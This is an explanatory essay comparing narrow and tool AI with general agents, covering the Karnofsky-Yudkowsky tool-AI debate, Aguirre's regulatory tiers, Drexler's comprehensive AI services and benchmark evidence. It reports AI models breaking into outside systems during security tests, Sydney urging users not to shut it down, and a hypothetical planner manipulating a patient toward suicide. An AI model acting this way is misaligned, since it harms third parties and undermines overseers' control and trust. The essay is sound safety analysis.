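# Narrow AI instead of general agents as a safer way to get AI's benefits

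## What the proposal is and the case for it

Narrow AI is software that is competent in one limited domain, such as chess or protein structure. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most of the intellectual tasks that a human can. The field has pursued general AI since its early days, and the largest AI companies now do so openly. Some researchers propose relying instead on specialised systems, and on systems that advise humans but leave the acting to them. They argue that people mostly want specific things from AI, such as medicines, scientific results and better services, and that these systems could supply much of that. Nobody would then need to build the kind of system these researchers fear, a general one that acts on its own.

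The proposal combines two limits that are easy to confuse. A developer can make a system narrow by restricting what it knows how to do, or make it a tool rather than an agent by restricting what it may do. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI" in 2012 for a system that computes and displays an answer or a plan and leaves a human to decide whether to act on it. A developer can apply either limit, both or neither, which gives four kinds of system.

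| | Tool (humans do the acting) | Agent (the system acts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Route planner | Self-driving car |
| **General** | General question-answerer | General agent |

AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and in how much they act on their own. A route planner finds the way, but the driver steers. A self-driving car contains a similar planner and can only drive, but it steers and brakes by itself, too fast for a passenger to approve each step. A general question-answerer can discuss a contract, a rash or a proof, but its replies affect the world only when someone acts on them. A general agent can pursue a goal in any of those fields by running programs, sending messages and spending money.

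The boundaries between narrow and general AI, and between tools and agents, are gradual. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), describes independence of action as a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. The second boundary may also be much easier for a developer to cross. Making a narrow system general takes new training on a huge scale, but turning a general question-answerer into an agent may take little more than a program that carries out its replies. It therefore matters whether each argument for the proposal supports limiting generality or limiting autonomy, and few support both.

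### Why limited systems might be safer

One argument for narrow AI is that a narrow system can lack the capabilities it would need to do harm that nobody asked for. To seek power, a system would have to represent such things as money, computers and the people who might switch it off. To deceive, it would have to predict what a listener believes. A chess program represents positions and moves, but not its owner or its power supply. Aguirre makes the related point that a narrow system's range of behavior is predictable. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it generally won't do anything except play chess. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

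This works for chess and proteins, but many useful systems do have a broad model of the world. Aguirre notes that even driving, which seems narrow, requires extensive knowledge of the world before a car is reliable enough for the road. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that, for safety, developers should bound a system's task but need not limit its knowledge. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve a translation system, for example, but the system would still only take in text, return text and end the episode.

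Bounded tasks also make AI systems easier to test. Relins and Birks (2026) make this case for policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. To build a narrow system, a developer has to define the task, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and train the system to match those answers more closely. This process yields an error rate with little extra work. Testers can break that rate down by ethnicity or age, vary the inputs to see which ones most affect a score, and document the uses for which the system is valid. None of this guarantees a good system, and Relins and Birks point to the poor record of some narrow systems in criminal justice. But people could establish that record because the systems' performance was measurable. A general model's summaries of witness statements are much harder to measure, because two good summaries may hardly share a sentence,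 and a summary with no false statements can still mislead by what it leaves out.

The same analysis counts against general tools as a compromise. Guidance for public bodies often relies on a human in the loop, a person who must approve each step before it takes effect. When a face-recognition system returns a match score, an officer can add context that the system lacks. But if a general tool returns a finished, fluent analysis, the officer can verify it only by redoing the work, which cancels out the time saved. Relins and Birks conclude that public bodies cannot have both full oversight of this kind and the full savings promised.

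Relins and Birks argue that a public body should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it exist. A body that chooses a general model should document why no narrow tool would do. They still count a general model inside a single-purpose app as general, because the app inherits the model's faults. They concede that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the training data may be missing, the task too new, or the development too expensive. If this is widely true, the rule leaves much of the work that people now want from AI to general models. For policing, they would rather pause the operational use of those models until someone can evaluate them for the job.

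Those who favour the proposal say people would give up little. Aguirre argues that we already have nuclear physicists, so improving nuclear physics requires better instruments for them rather than an AI that is a nuclear physicist. Some of the most capable systems are also narrow and need relatively little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. *The Hopium Wars* (Max Tegmark, 2024) lists medicine, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and customised education among the things that tools can deliver. *A song for a better future with AI*, by a writer who had made a similar case in 2023, presents systems like AlphaFold as a middle way between stopping AI development entirely and an unregulated race.

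Aguirre concedes that cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting, unlike a catastrophe, is reversible, because humanity can build AGI once someone can guarantee its safety, and almost everyone will still get the benefits. People who die of a curable disease during the wait will not. The claim that tools can deliver nearly everything is also a forecast, and it depends on how many of the remaining problems can be divided into tasks that someone can specify in advance.

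Events in 2026 gave a concrete reason to worry about general agents. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

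The models stuck to their assigned, bounded goal throughout, but nothing limited the means they could choose. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents therefore support restricting what a system may do. They are weaker evidence for making systems narrow, since a narrow hacking agent with the same open connection might have done the same.

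### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre's essay, published in March 2025, proposes a programme of legislation based on this case. He adds a third dimension to breadth and freedom of action, which is how good the system is at its tasks. He calls the three properties generality, autonomy and intelligence, and he places the most acute danger where a system is high in all of them. He reserves the term "full AGI" for systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. Such a system could replace people wholesale, including the people who develop AI, and so could produce better versions of itself. He doubts that anyone could stay in charge of the result, and compares anyone who tried to a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the boss.

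He would still allow many kinds of AI, including systems that have only one of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, is highly capable within one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under supervision. These include a highly capable general question-answerer that takes no actions and general assistants of roughly human ability. He would also permit composite systems in which many limited components work together under human oversight, provided that no component comes close to AGI.

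The plan sorts systems into five tiers. A "safety case" is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
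| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case with guaranteed bounds on risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above the computing caps | Ban | Ban |

The sorting is rough. In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, which puts it in tier 1. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and a set of video games, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it falls in tier 2 and would need registration and audits.

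The hardest limits in the plan are the tier 4 caps, which are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that make up AI computation. No one could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or run a system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Reporting to a regulator would start at 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When Aguirre wrote, leading models took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, below the cap. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of that period, would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person, so the speed cap would hold a system of that type to roughly human pace. The count for a small model that learned from a larger one includes the larger one's training, so developers couldn't use such models to get around the training cap.

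Enforcement would rely on hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments could require chips to be built so that large clusters stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would later take over the monitoring.

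Aguirre concedes that the caps would become less effective over time. He cites a finding that, in image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, a capability that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about five years, which is the threshold at which reporting begins. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually the cap would restrict ordinary computing.

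Liability would do the work that a limit on computation cannot. Under the plan, the law would treat the creation and operation of a system high in all three properties as abnormally dangerous, like the transport of explosives. Developers would answer for any harm whether or not they had been careless, all the firms responsible would share that liability, and executives could face personal and even criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer escapes to the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to show fault, by demonstrating that its system meets one of five conditions:

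- Its computation stays at least ten times below the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, meaning that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement.
- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

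A self-driving car qualifies as narrow, and a general question-answerer may qualify as passive. The phrase about modification limits which systems count as passive, however. Aguirre notes elsewhere in the essay that developers can turn language models into agents by wrapping other software around them, and a model that converts so easily should not qualify.

### The loose use of "tool"

Tegmark defines a tool as any AI "that we can control" and that is useful for a particular purpose. Critics objected that this definition leaves out who does the acting. An agent that works alone for a week counts as a tool if someone can control it, so advising people to build tools amounts to advising them to build AI safely, which nobody disputes. The objection seems right about the definition's wording. Tegmark counts self-driving cars and current military AI as tools, and he excludes AGI because, he says,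 no one yet knows how to control it.

Part of the same complaint applies to Aguirre. He too describes tool AI as controllable AI, and his examples include "competent but narrow and controllable agents". The fifth exemption from strict liability would cover any system, even a general agent, if the guarantee were good enough. But a regulator can apply the other four without first deciding whether anyone can control the system, by counting operations, comparing the system with human experts, listing the tasks it was built for, or trying to make it act unaided.

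The guarantee is also stricter than the word "controllable" suggests. Aguirre wants a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a justification for it, as regulators demand for aircraft. The best justification would be a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a human can always shut it down, but in 2025 he thought such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties. The objection therefore doesn't defeat his proposal, though the name "tool AI" is slightly misleading, because much of what it covers is narrow AI or AI of modest ability, and some of it takes actions.

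### Drexler's services

If every component has to stay limited, it is not obvious how the whole could do everything people want from a general system. Aguirre refers to Drexler, who developed an answer called comprehensive AI services (CAIS) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Companies deploy AI to perform tasks such as translation, speech recognition and search, which Drexler calls services. Software engineers routinely build complex services out of simpler ones, some of which only coordinate the others. Drexler then makes the important claim that developing a new service is itself a service and can also be divided into parts.

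Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new type of scan. One AI system interprets the request and asks the doctors to clarify it. Another proposes designs, and others build and test candidates. After release, more systems monitor the product, gather complaints and prepare upgrades. A further model, trained on law, news, fiction and advice columns, predicts which features people would object to. No single system could run the hospital or do research on its own, and the result is another narrow product. But the collection can do this for any request, so the range of tasks it can handle keeps growing. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, so by his definition the collection is generally intelligent although no system within it is.

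Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks of AI researchers, and progress will accelerate. He expects the research process as a whole to improve, with stable systems building other stable systems, whereas earlier writers pictured a single agent that rewrites itself. A trained system need not contain the algorithm that trained it. A finished translator, for example, can be released as a fixed object that testers examine at length before anyone relies on it. Basic research on algorithms could then run fast with little supervision, because it only produces better components. Human guidance belongs in the design of applications, where developers need it anyway to find out what the customer wants.

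Drexler's proposal allows agents. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, so the services will include developing stable agents for particular tasks. He argues that a general, self-modifying agent is not needed to produce the other services, and that it would be harder to build than they are and offer nothing they lack. He also does not think that task-bound agents would drift towards seeking power. A system that developers have optimised to deliver a set result, with set resources, by a set time, would do its job worse if it spent effort on acquiring more computers.

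That last argument depends on all the bounds being in place. The models in Anthropic's incidents had a definite task, but they reached far outside their intended surroundings to complete it because the bound on resources had failed. Drexler would probably regard this as an engineering fault that developers should avoid under his model, and he grants that CAIS brings "ample risks" of its own. Bad actors could use the services, and someone could use them to build the kind of agent that the model makes unnecessary. A large collection of services might also begin to behave like an agent, and the conditions under which this might happen need further study.

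Drexler thinks there is remarkably little incentive to build risky self-modifying agents, since AI services would already do the work. But Aguirre, writing six years later, sees companies racing to build general agents and concludes that only law will stop them.

The Tool AI Pathway, a more recent scenario, describes a future of powerful but controllable systems with limited agency, which assist people and do not act autonomously. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it in 2025 for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They drew on interviews with researchers, including Aguirre, and report that nearly every expert preferred such a future, at least for the near term. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that a permanent ban on AI agents had won one vote out of 39 in a poll on the same forum. Someone from the project replied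 that the interviewees had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution that would keep the option of AGI open until society is better prepared, and that they might have answered differently about a future "locked in forever".

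## What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012

The distinction between tools and agents became prominent through a charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and had repeatedly been asked to assess the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small non-profit that studied the dangers of general AI. In May, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, answered in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

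The institute expected a future AGI to have a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and to be powerful enough to reshape the world to make that number as high as possible. It therefore wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one that fits what humans want. Karnofsky thought this plan would be extremely dangerous even if the institute carried it out well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even with a safety proof checked by a hundred of the world's best-qualified people, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He preferred a kind of AI that people could test before it did anything.

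### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program gains nothing if the driver accepts its suggestion, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky proposed that a general AI could work in the same way, and he said that a tool and an agent differ in their instructions.

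| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Work out from the data D which action A gives the highest value of P | The same |
| **Step 2** | Show the user A, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

Neither set of tool instructions tells the program to make P high in the real world, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything.

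Programmers can choose either version of step 2 whenever step 1 is a separate piece of code, which Karnofsky believed was the case in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, the programmers of an AGI could leave out the code that carries out the actions.

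Karnofsky distinguished his tool from oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Writers at the time usually imagined an oracle as an agent that has its own goals and that humans keep confined. Others imagined an agent whose goal is to answer helpfully, but he thought such a goal would be about as hard to specify as Friendliness. His tool would have no goals. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. Researchers could even use it to examine the consequences of a proposed utility function before giving that function to an agent.

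He also answered three objections he had heard in conversation. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, yielding a better tool. He also thought that any program capable of such improvements would already be a very useful general tool.

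Another objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is a form of action. In Karnofsky's design, the program treats its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a short list of safe queries. If more data would help, it displays a suggestion for how to get it. People could drop particular review steps once experience showed that the process worked.

The last objection was that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. Karnofsky did not deny this, but argued that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it gives no reason to think that people who build tools would gain power first.

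### A general system run as a tool

Karnofsky was defending a general AI run as a tool, not narrow AI. All his examples are narrow, from Google Maps to the chess program Rybka, but he wrote of a "tool-AGI". The question of whether he meant narrow AI had come up a year earlier in his emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn suspects that the "Google Maps AGI" is a narrow system, safe only because it falls well short of humans at something crucial such as programming. Karnofsky answers that he does not think of it as "necessarily narrow". Tallinn then agrees to assume that it outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task.

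Karnofsky expected people to build many revolutionary narrow AI systems before anyone built an AGI. He thought teams using these systems would probably make the institute's work obsolete, and that a specialised "philosopher AI", for example, might quickly surpass it. But this was a forecast, and he did not propose that developers stop at narrow systems for safety.

Karnofsky's argument supports limiting what a system may do, but it gives no reason to limit what the system knows, because planning can be separated from action in both narrow and general planners. His evidence, however, comes entirely from narrow systems, whose good record may be partly due to their narrowness. Google Maps can't deceive a driver because it has no model of the driver's beliefs, but a general tool would have one. His examples are therefore better evidence for narrow tools than for the general tool he had in mind.

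Karnofsky did not think a general tool would be safe for just anyone to use. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he calls it enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worries that someone would use it to take control of the world. Tallinn added that a simple "master" program could repeatedly ask the tool for the best next step towards some goal and carry out each answer. In his example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such a loop would probably turn the tool into an agent, but he did not expect sensible people to build one. He wrote that hooking up Google Maps to drive a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

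Tallinn also predicted that rival groups would feel pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably win anyway.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky based much of his reply on a short piece of pseudocode that Karnofsky had sent to Tallinn. The program works as follows:

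1. It turns the user's request into a utility function.
2. It goes through every possible action and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores each outcome with the utility function and keeps the action with the highest score.
4. It reports that action through a display like that of Google Maps, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky said that only the prediction step needed abilities that existing people and computers lacked, and that programmers might get it by copying the human method of prediction onto better hardware. Yudkowsky listed four parts that nobody had explained: understanding the user's wishes, modelling the world, searching for plans, and explaining the result.

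The search is a problem because no program can check every possible action. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and the faster methods return one that is only close to the best. A computer can work out exactly where any sequence of moves on a Rubik's Cube leads, but by Yudkowsky's account researchers took about 30 years to find a program that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that improved on human plans in every field would need to do original research of this kind and write its own code. Its answers would also depend on which plans its search method could easily generate, not only on what the user wanted.

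Explaining the result may be just as hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by showing a tree of billions of possible continuations. A general planner might return a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, and in 2012 humans could not verify that the protein would fold as predicted. AlphaFold now offers a partial check on the folding, but not on whether the protein would cure cancer. After taking enough answers on faith, the designers will be tempted to require that users understand the plan. The program then has to choose its explanations by their effect on the user.

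Yudkowsky showed what could go wrong with an example he adapted from a commenter. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. One possible report recommends a drug that costs $10,000 and works nine times out of ten. In another, the program tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable. The program predicts that a patient who reads this second report will commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the prediction of death come true. If the program scores reports on cost, success and accuracy, the second report scores better on all three.

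Other scoring rules fail differently. A program that scores only how good the outcome is may tell the patient something false if that leads to an outcome it rates highly. If it scores the patient's happiness, it may persuade the patient to take drugs. In each case the program only displays text, but it chooses the text for what it will make the reader do.

This problem does not arise in Karnofsky's pseudocode as written. That program scores the actions a user might take, and a fixed routine displays the one with the highest score. Suicide might still score highest as a cure, but the patient would read the suggestion and refuse. Manipulation becomes possible once the program chooses its wording for its predicted effect on the reader. The disagreement is therefore about whether a fixed display could make a superhuman plan understandable. It can do so for a driving route, but Yudkowsky's doubts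 seem well founded for a long plan that relies on unfamiliar science.

Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that software normally gives advice and waits. A computer reallocates its memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs they interact with, but those are a small part of all software. Usually a human's approval would take too long or add too little to be worth waiting for, and AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps. This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would be a tool by default, but it does not show that a tool would be unsafe.

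Yudkowsky accepted that Karnofsky's tool, which he called a "planning Oracle" that does not modify itself, might turn out to be the best design. But he denied that it was the obvious one, since many distinguished researchers had favoured other solutions. He also argued that judging its safety would require the kind of specialists the institute wanted to employ.

### A tool version of AIXI

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, to try to make his proposal more precise. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where the reward is a number it receives as part of its input. AIXI is defined exactly, though no real computer could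 run it. Yudkowsky had written that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button, and that Hutter had come to see this after discussions with the institute.

Karnofsky's comment described a tool version in four stages:

1. A program computes the best policy from Hutter's equation, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. It contains no code for carrying the policy out.
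2. People examine the policy. If it looks destructive, they adjust the program, for example by changing the goal, and run it again.
3. When a policy looks safe and desirable, people carry it out by other means.
4. They repeat this until they trust the program to produce safe policies, and only then consider automating more.

He argued that this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

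Yudkowsky answered that even the first stage would fail. The programs AIXI considers need only predict the next input, so they may represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or anything else. Nobody would know which part of such a model stood for a patient or a city. The policy would be a series of raw output signals, which no fixed routine could turn into readable advice. AIXI can maximise something it computes from its inputs, such as the reward signal, but for the same reason nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. Yudkowsky considered this an unsolved problem even for a very simple simulated universe.

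The program would also struggle to answer questions about a plan's effects, because people who ask mean the effects they care about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that would rescue his grandmother from a burning house but destroy her music collection. A program that does not know that music is valuable may not mention the loss, and it would never finish if it tried to list every consequence instead.

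These points seem decisive against the AIXI version. Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI only for its precision and did not see it as a promising path. He pointed out that developers of ordinary software face similar difficulties and overcome them. He could not make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could learn what he needed from its route display. Developers usually build a program, inspect its results and revise it, without first proving that it is safe, and he asked why AGI should be different.

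Yudkowsky distrusted such comparisons, which he called "reference class tennis", because each side can choose the one that suits it. His counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it made a particular recommendation. He said the same of neural networks. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the whole difficulty. Karnofsky suspected the Netflix teams had good ways to see why their system recommended a film. He asked for examples of existing software where proof in advance had worked better, and another reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation code.

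Later AI development has fit Yudkowsky's view of transparency and Karnofsky's view of how AI would be built. Today's general systems are neural networks, and their developers cannot simply read off the reasons for an answer. Companies build these systems by training, testing and revising them, without first proving them safe. They now test agents the same way, although Karnofsky had reserved automation for the last stage.

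### How the predictions turned out

In April 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, West asked readers of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) to score the two sides. JP Addison thought both had been fairly wrong. AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected, yet it was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought such generality would require agency. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed that AI was so non-agentic, noting that language models predict the behaviour of humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

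The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was heading by default towards the agents the institute had feared. He said he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without humans, unless coordination had held agents back. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents could already take long series of actions on their own.

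*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, the same question on LessWrong, drew different replies. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but judged that a rival forecast by the essayist Gwern was winning. Gwern had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would displace tools because they would be more useful. Another reply was about understanding users' wishes. Researchers at the institute had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. Yet ChatGPT mostly interpreted requests with common sense. That suggests the first of Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts was easier to build than he implied, although a system can understand a wish without reliably acting on it.

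The language models of 2023 showed that a general system need not be an agent, as Karnofsky had argued. But he had also told Tallinn that people would probably write the algorithm for general intelligence themselves, and had found it hard to imagine a general system learning by trial and error. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of text, and they lack the separate, readable step that he expected would list actions and score them. His forecast that tools would be the default held for only a few years, until developers connected the models to programs much like Tallinn's master loop.

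Karnofsky had revised his view well before then. In 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He added that this method and deep learning seemed to make transparency extremely hard. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He was also influenced by the fact that no AI researcher he knew of had used his distinction between tools and agents to answer *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before. Later, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on his blog, Cold Takes, he described a "real and large risk" that AI systems would aim to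 defeat humanity and succeed, though he rejected the view that this was certain.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded that July, he acknowledged that he was not neutral because he is married to the company's president. He described AI as potentially the "second advanced species" and rated humanity's handling of it close to 0 out of 10. He would like slower progress and sees no way to make the risk low without government policy. In 2012 he had discussed the race for power in terms of stopping reckless programmers. He now expects most AI companies to race whether or not Anthropic drops out, because many don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down.

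## Whether competition favours general systems and agents

Competition pushes AI companies towards generality if one system that handles many tasks costs less than a separate system for each. It pushes them towards agency if customers prefer systems that act without waiting for a human. A company could respond to only one of these pressures, by selling a general system that only answers questions or a narrow program that trades without waiting for a human. Karnofsky's 2012 answer dealt with reckless groups racing for power, but these pressures also affect careful companies with ordinary customers.

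### One system or many

*Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?*, an entry in AISafety.info's online FAQ about AI risk, argues that building a narrow AI for every task would take a great deal of money and time, whereas a developer can apply one general system to many tasks. For this to be worthwhile, the general system's architecture must be simple enough to scale up, and the system must not lose too much ability on narrow tasks or need so much extra computation that it cancels the advantage. The transformer, the neural network design behind GPT, meets the first condition because its performance improves predictably with size and training data. The entry says that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind seem to believe these conditions hold.

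Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes. He thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and expected some tasks to change and new ones to appear before the work was finished. Even *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay in favour of narrow AI, concedes that the specialised systems may be harder and costlier to develop than one AGI. Drexler's model would reduce the cost by automating the development of new services, but someone would first have to build the services that develop the others.

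The condition about narrow tasks is the easiest to check, because researchers have compared specialised and general models on the same tests. Specialised models do well when the task is well defined and there are plenty of examples to learn from. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested models with under a billion parameters on relation extraction (identifying how two things named in a sentence are related). After training on the task, the small models scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard test, while leading general models without that training scored 0.70. But one small model trained on both general and literary text scored within about 0.02 of the specialist in each domain, so it lost little by covering both.

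Specialised models do worse when a task requires broader reasoning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared 19 general language models with Jev, a model specialised in choosing from a fixed set of answers. Jev came first on two tests of knowledge and common sense but last on MathQA, a test of mathematical reasoning, where it scored 17.7 percentage points below the median of the leading models. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which asks models to interpret visual evidence from experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models 25.0%.

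*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by the developers of a very large general model, compares it with a specialised model trained on the same biological data. The developers made the wording of the data more fluent for the general model. It scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, against 2.57 for the specialised model, and 72.70 against 19.79 on a protein function task. The general model was also larger, so the result doesn't separate the effect of generality from that of size. For a company, though, generality and size go together, because it can spread the cost of a very large model over many uses.

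A specialised model's lead may also be short. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its own systems. It made one of them, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 extra training in programming and a hand-built procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate solutions. This raised the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 2214. A later general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-built procedure. On the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The comparison was uneven, because OpenAI had used much more computation to train o3 than o1. Still, a company that pays for specialisation has to consider whether the next general model will overtake it.

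Medical studies conflict on whether specialised or general systems give better answers. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. All three general models lost more often than they won, though Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to even. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and its margin fell to 14.1 points on questions from an independent test. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* found the opposite in another blinded comparison, in which the general ChatGPT-5 Thinking beat both OpenEvidence and a certified medical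 device called Prof. Valmed.

General models also perform worse when they have to work as general agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first in settings built for one domain and then in a general setting. Most did 10% to 30% worse on average in the general setting. The drop is large enough to matter commercially, but the models were the same in both settings, so a company can avoid much of it by putting a general model inside a product for one job.

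Competition seems to lead to specialised products built on general models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that language models have made a translation app almost trivial to develop, but that a social media company's recommendation system still needs up to a million lines of code around its models. Building on general models keeps specialised products in business but doesn't give the safety benefit of narrow AI, because the model inside still has its general abilities.

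The cost advantage of general models may be smaller than it looks. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that these models acquire skills one domain at a time, through practice. An engineer at a company that supplies training environments may spend a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If most skills require this kind of work, a general model is partly a collection of specialised training projects that share a network.

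Major scientific results have come from both narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, and general ones. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring it found with AI. In mathematics, general models are now ahead of narrow ones. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December Anthropic posted a paper, credited to its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

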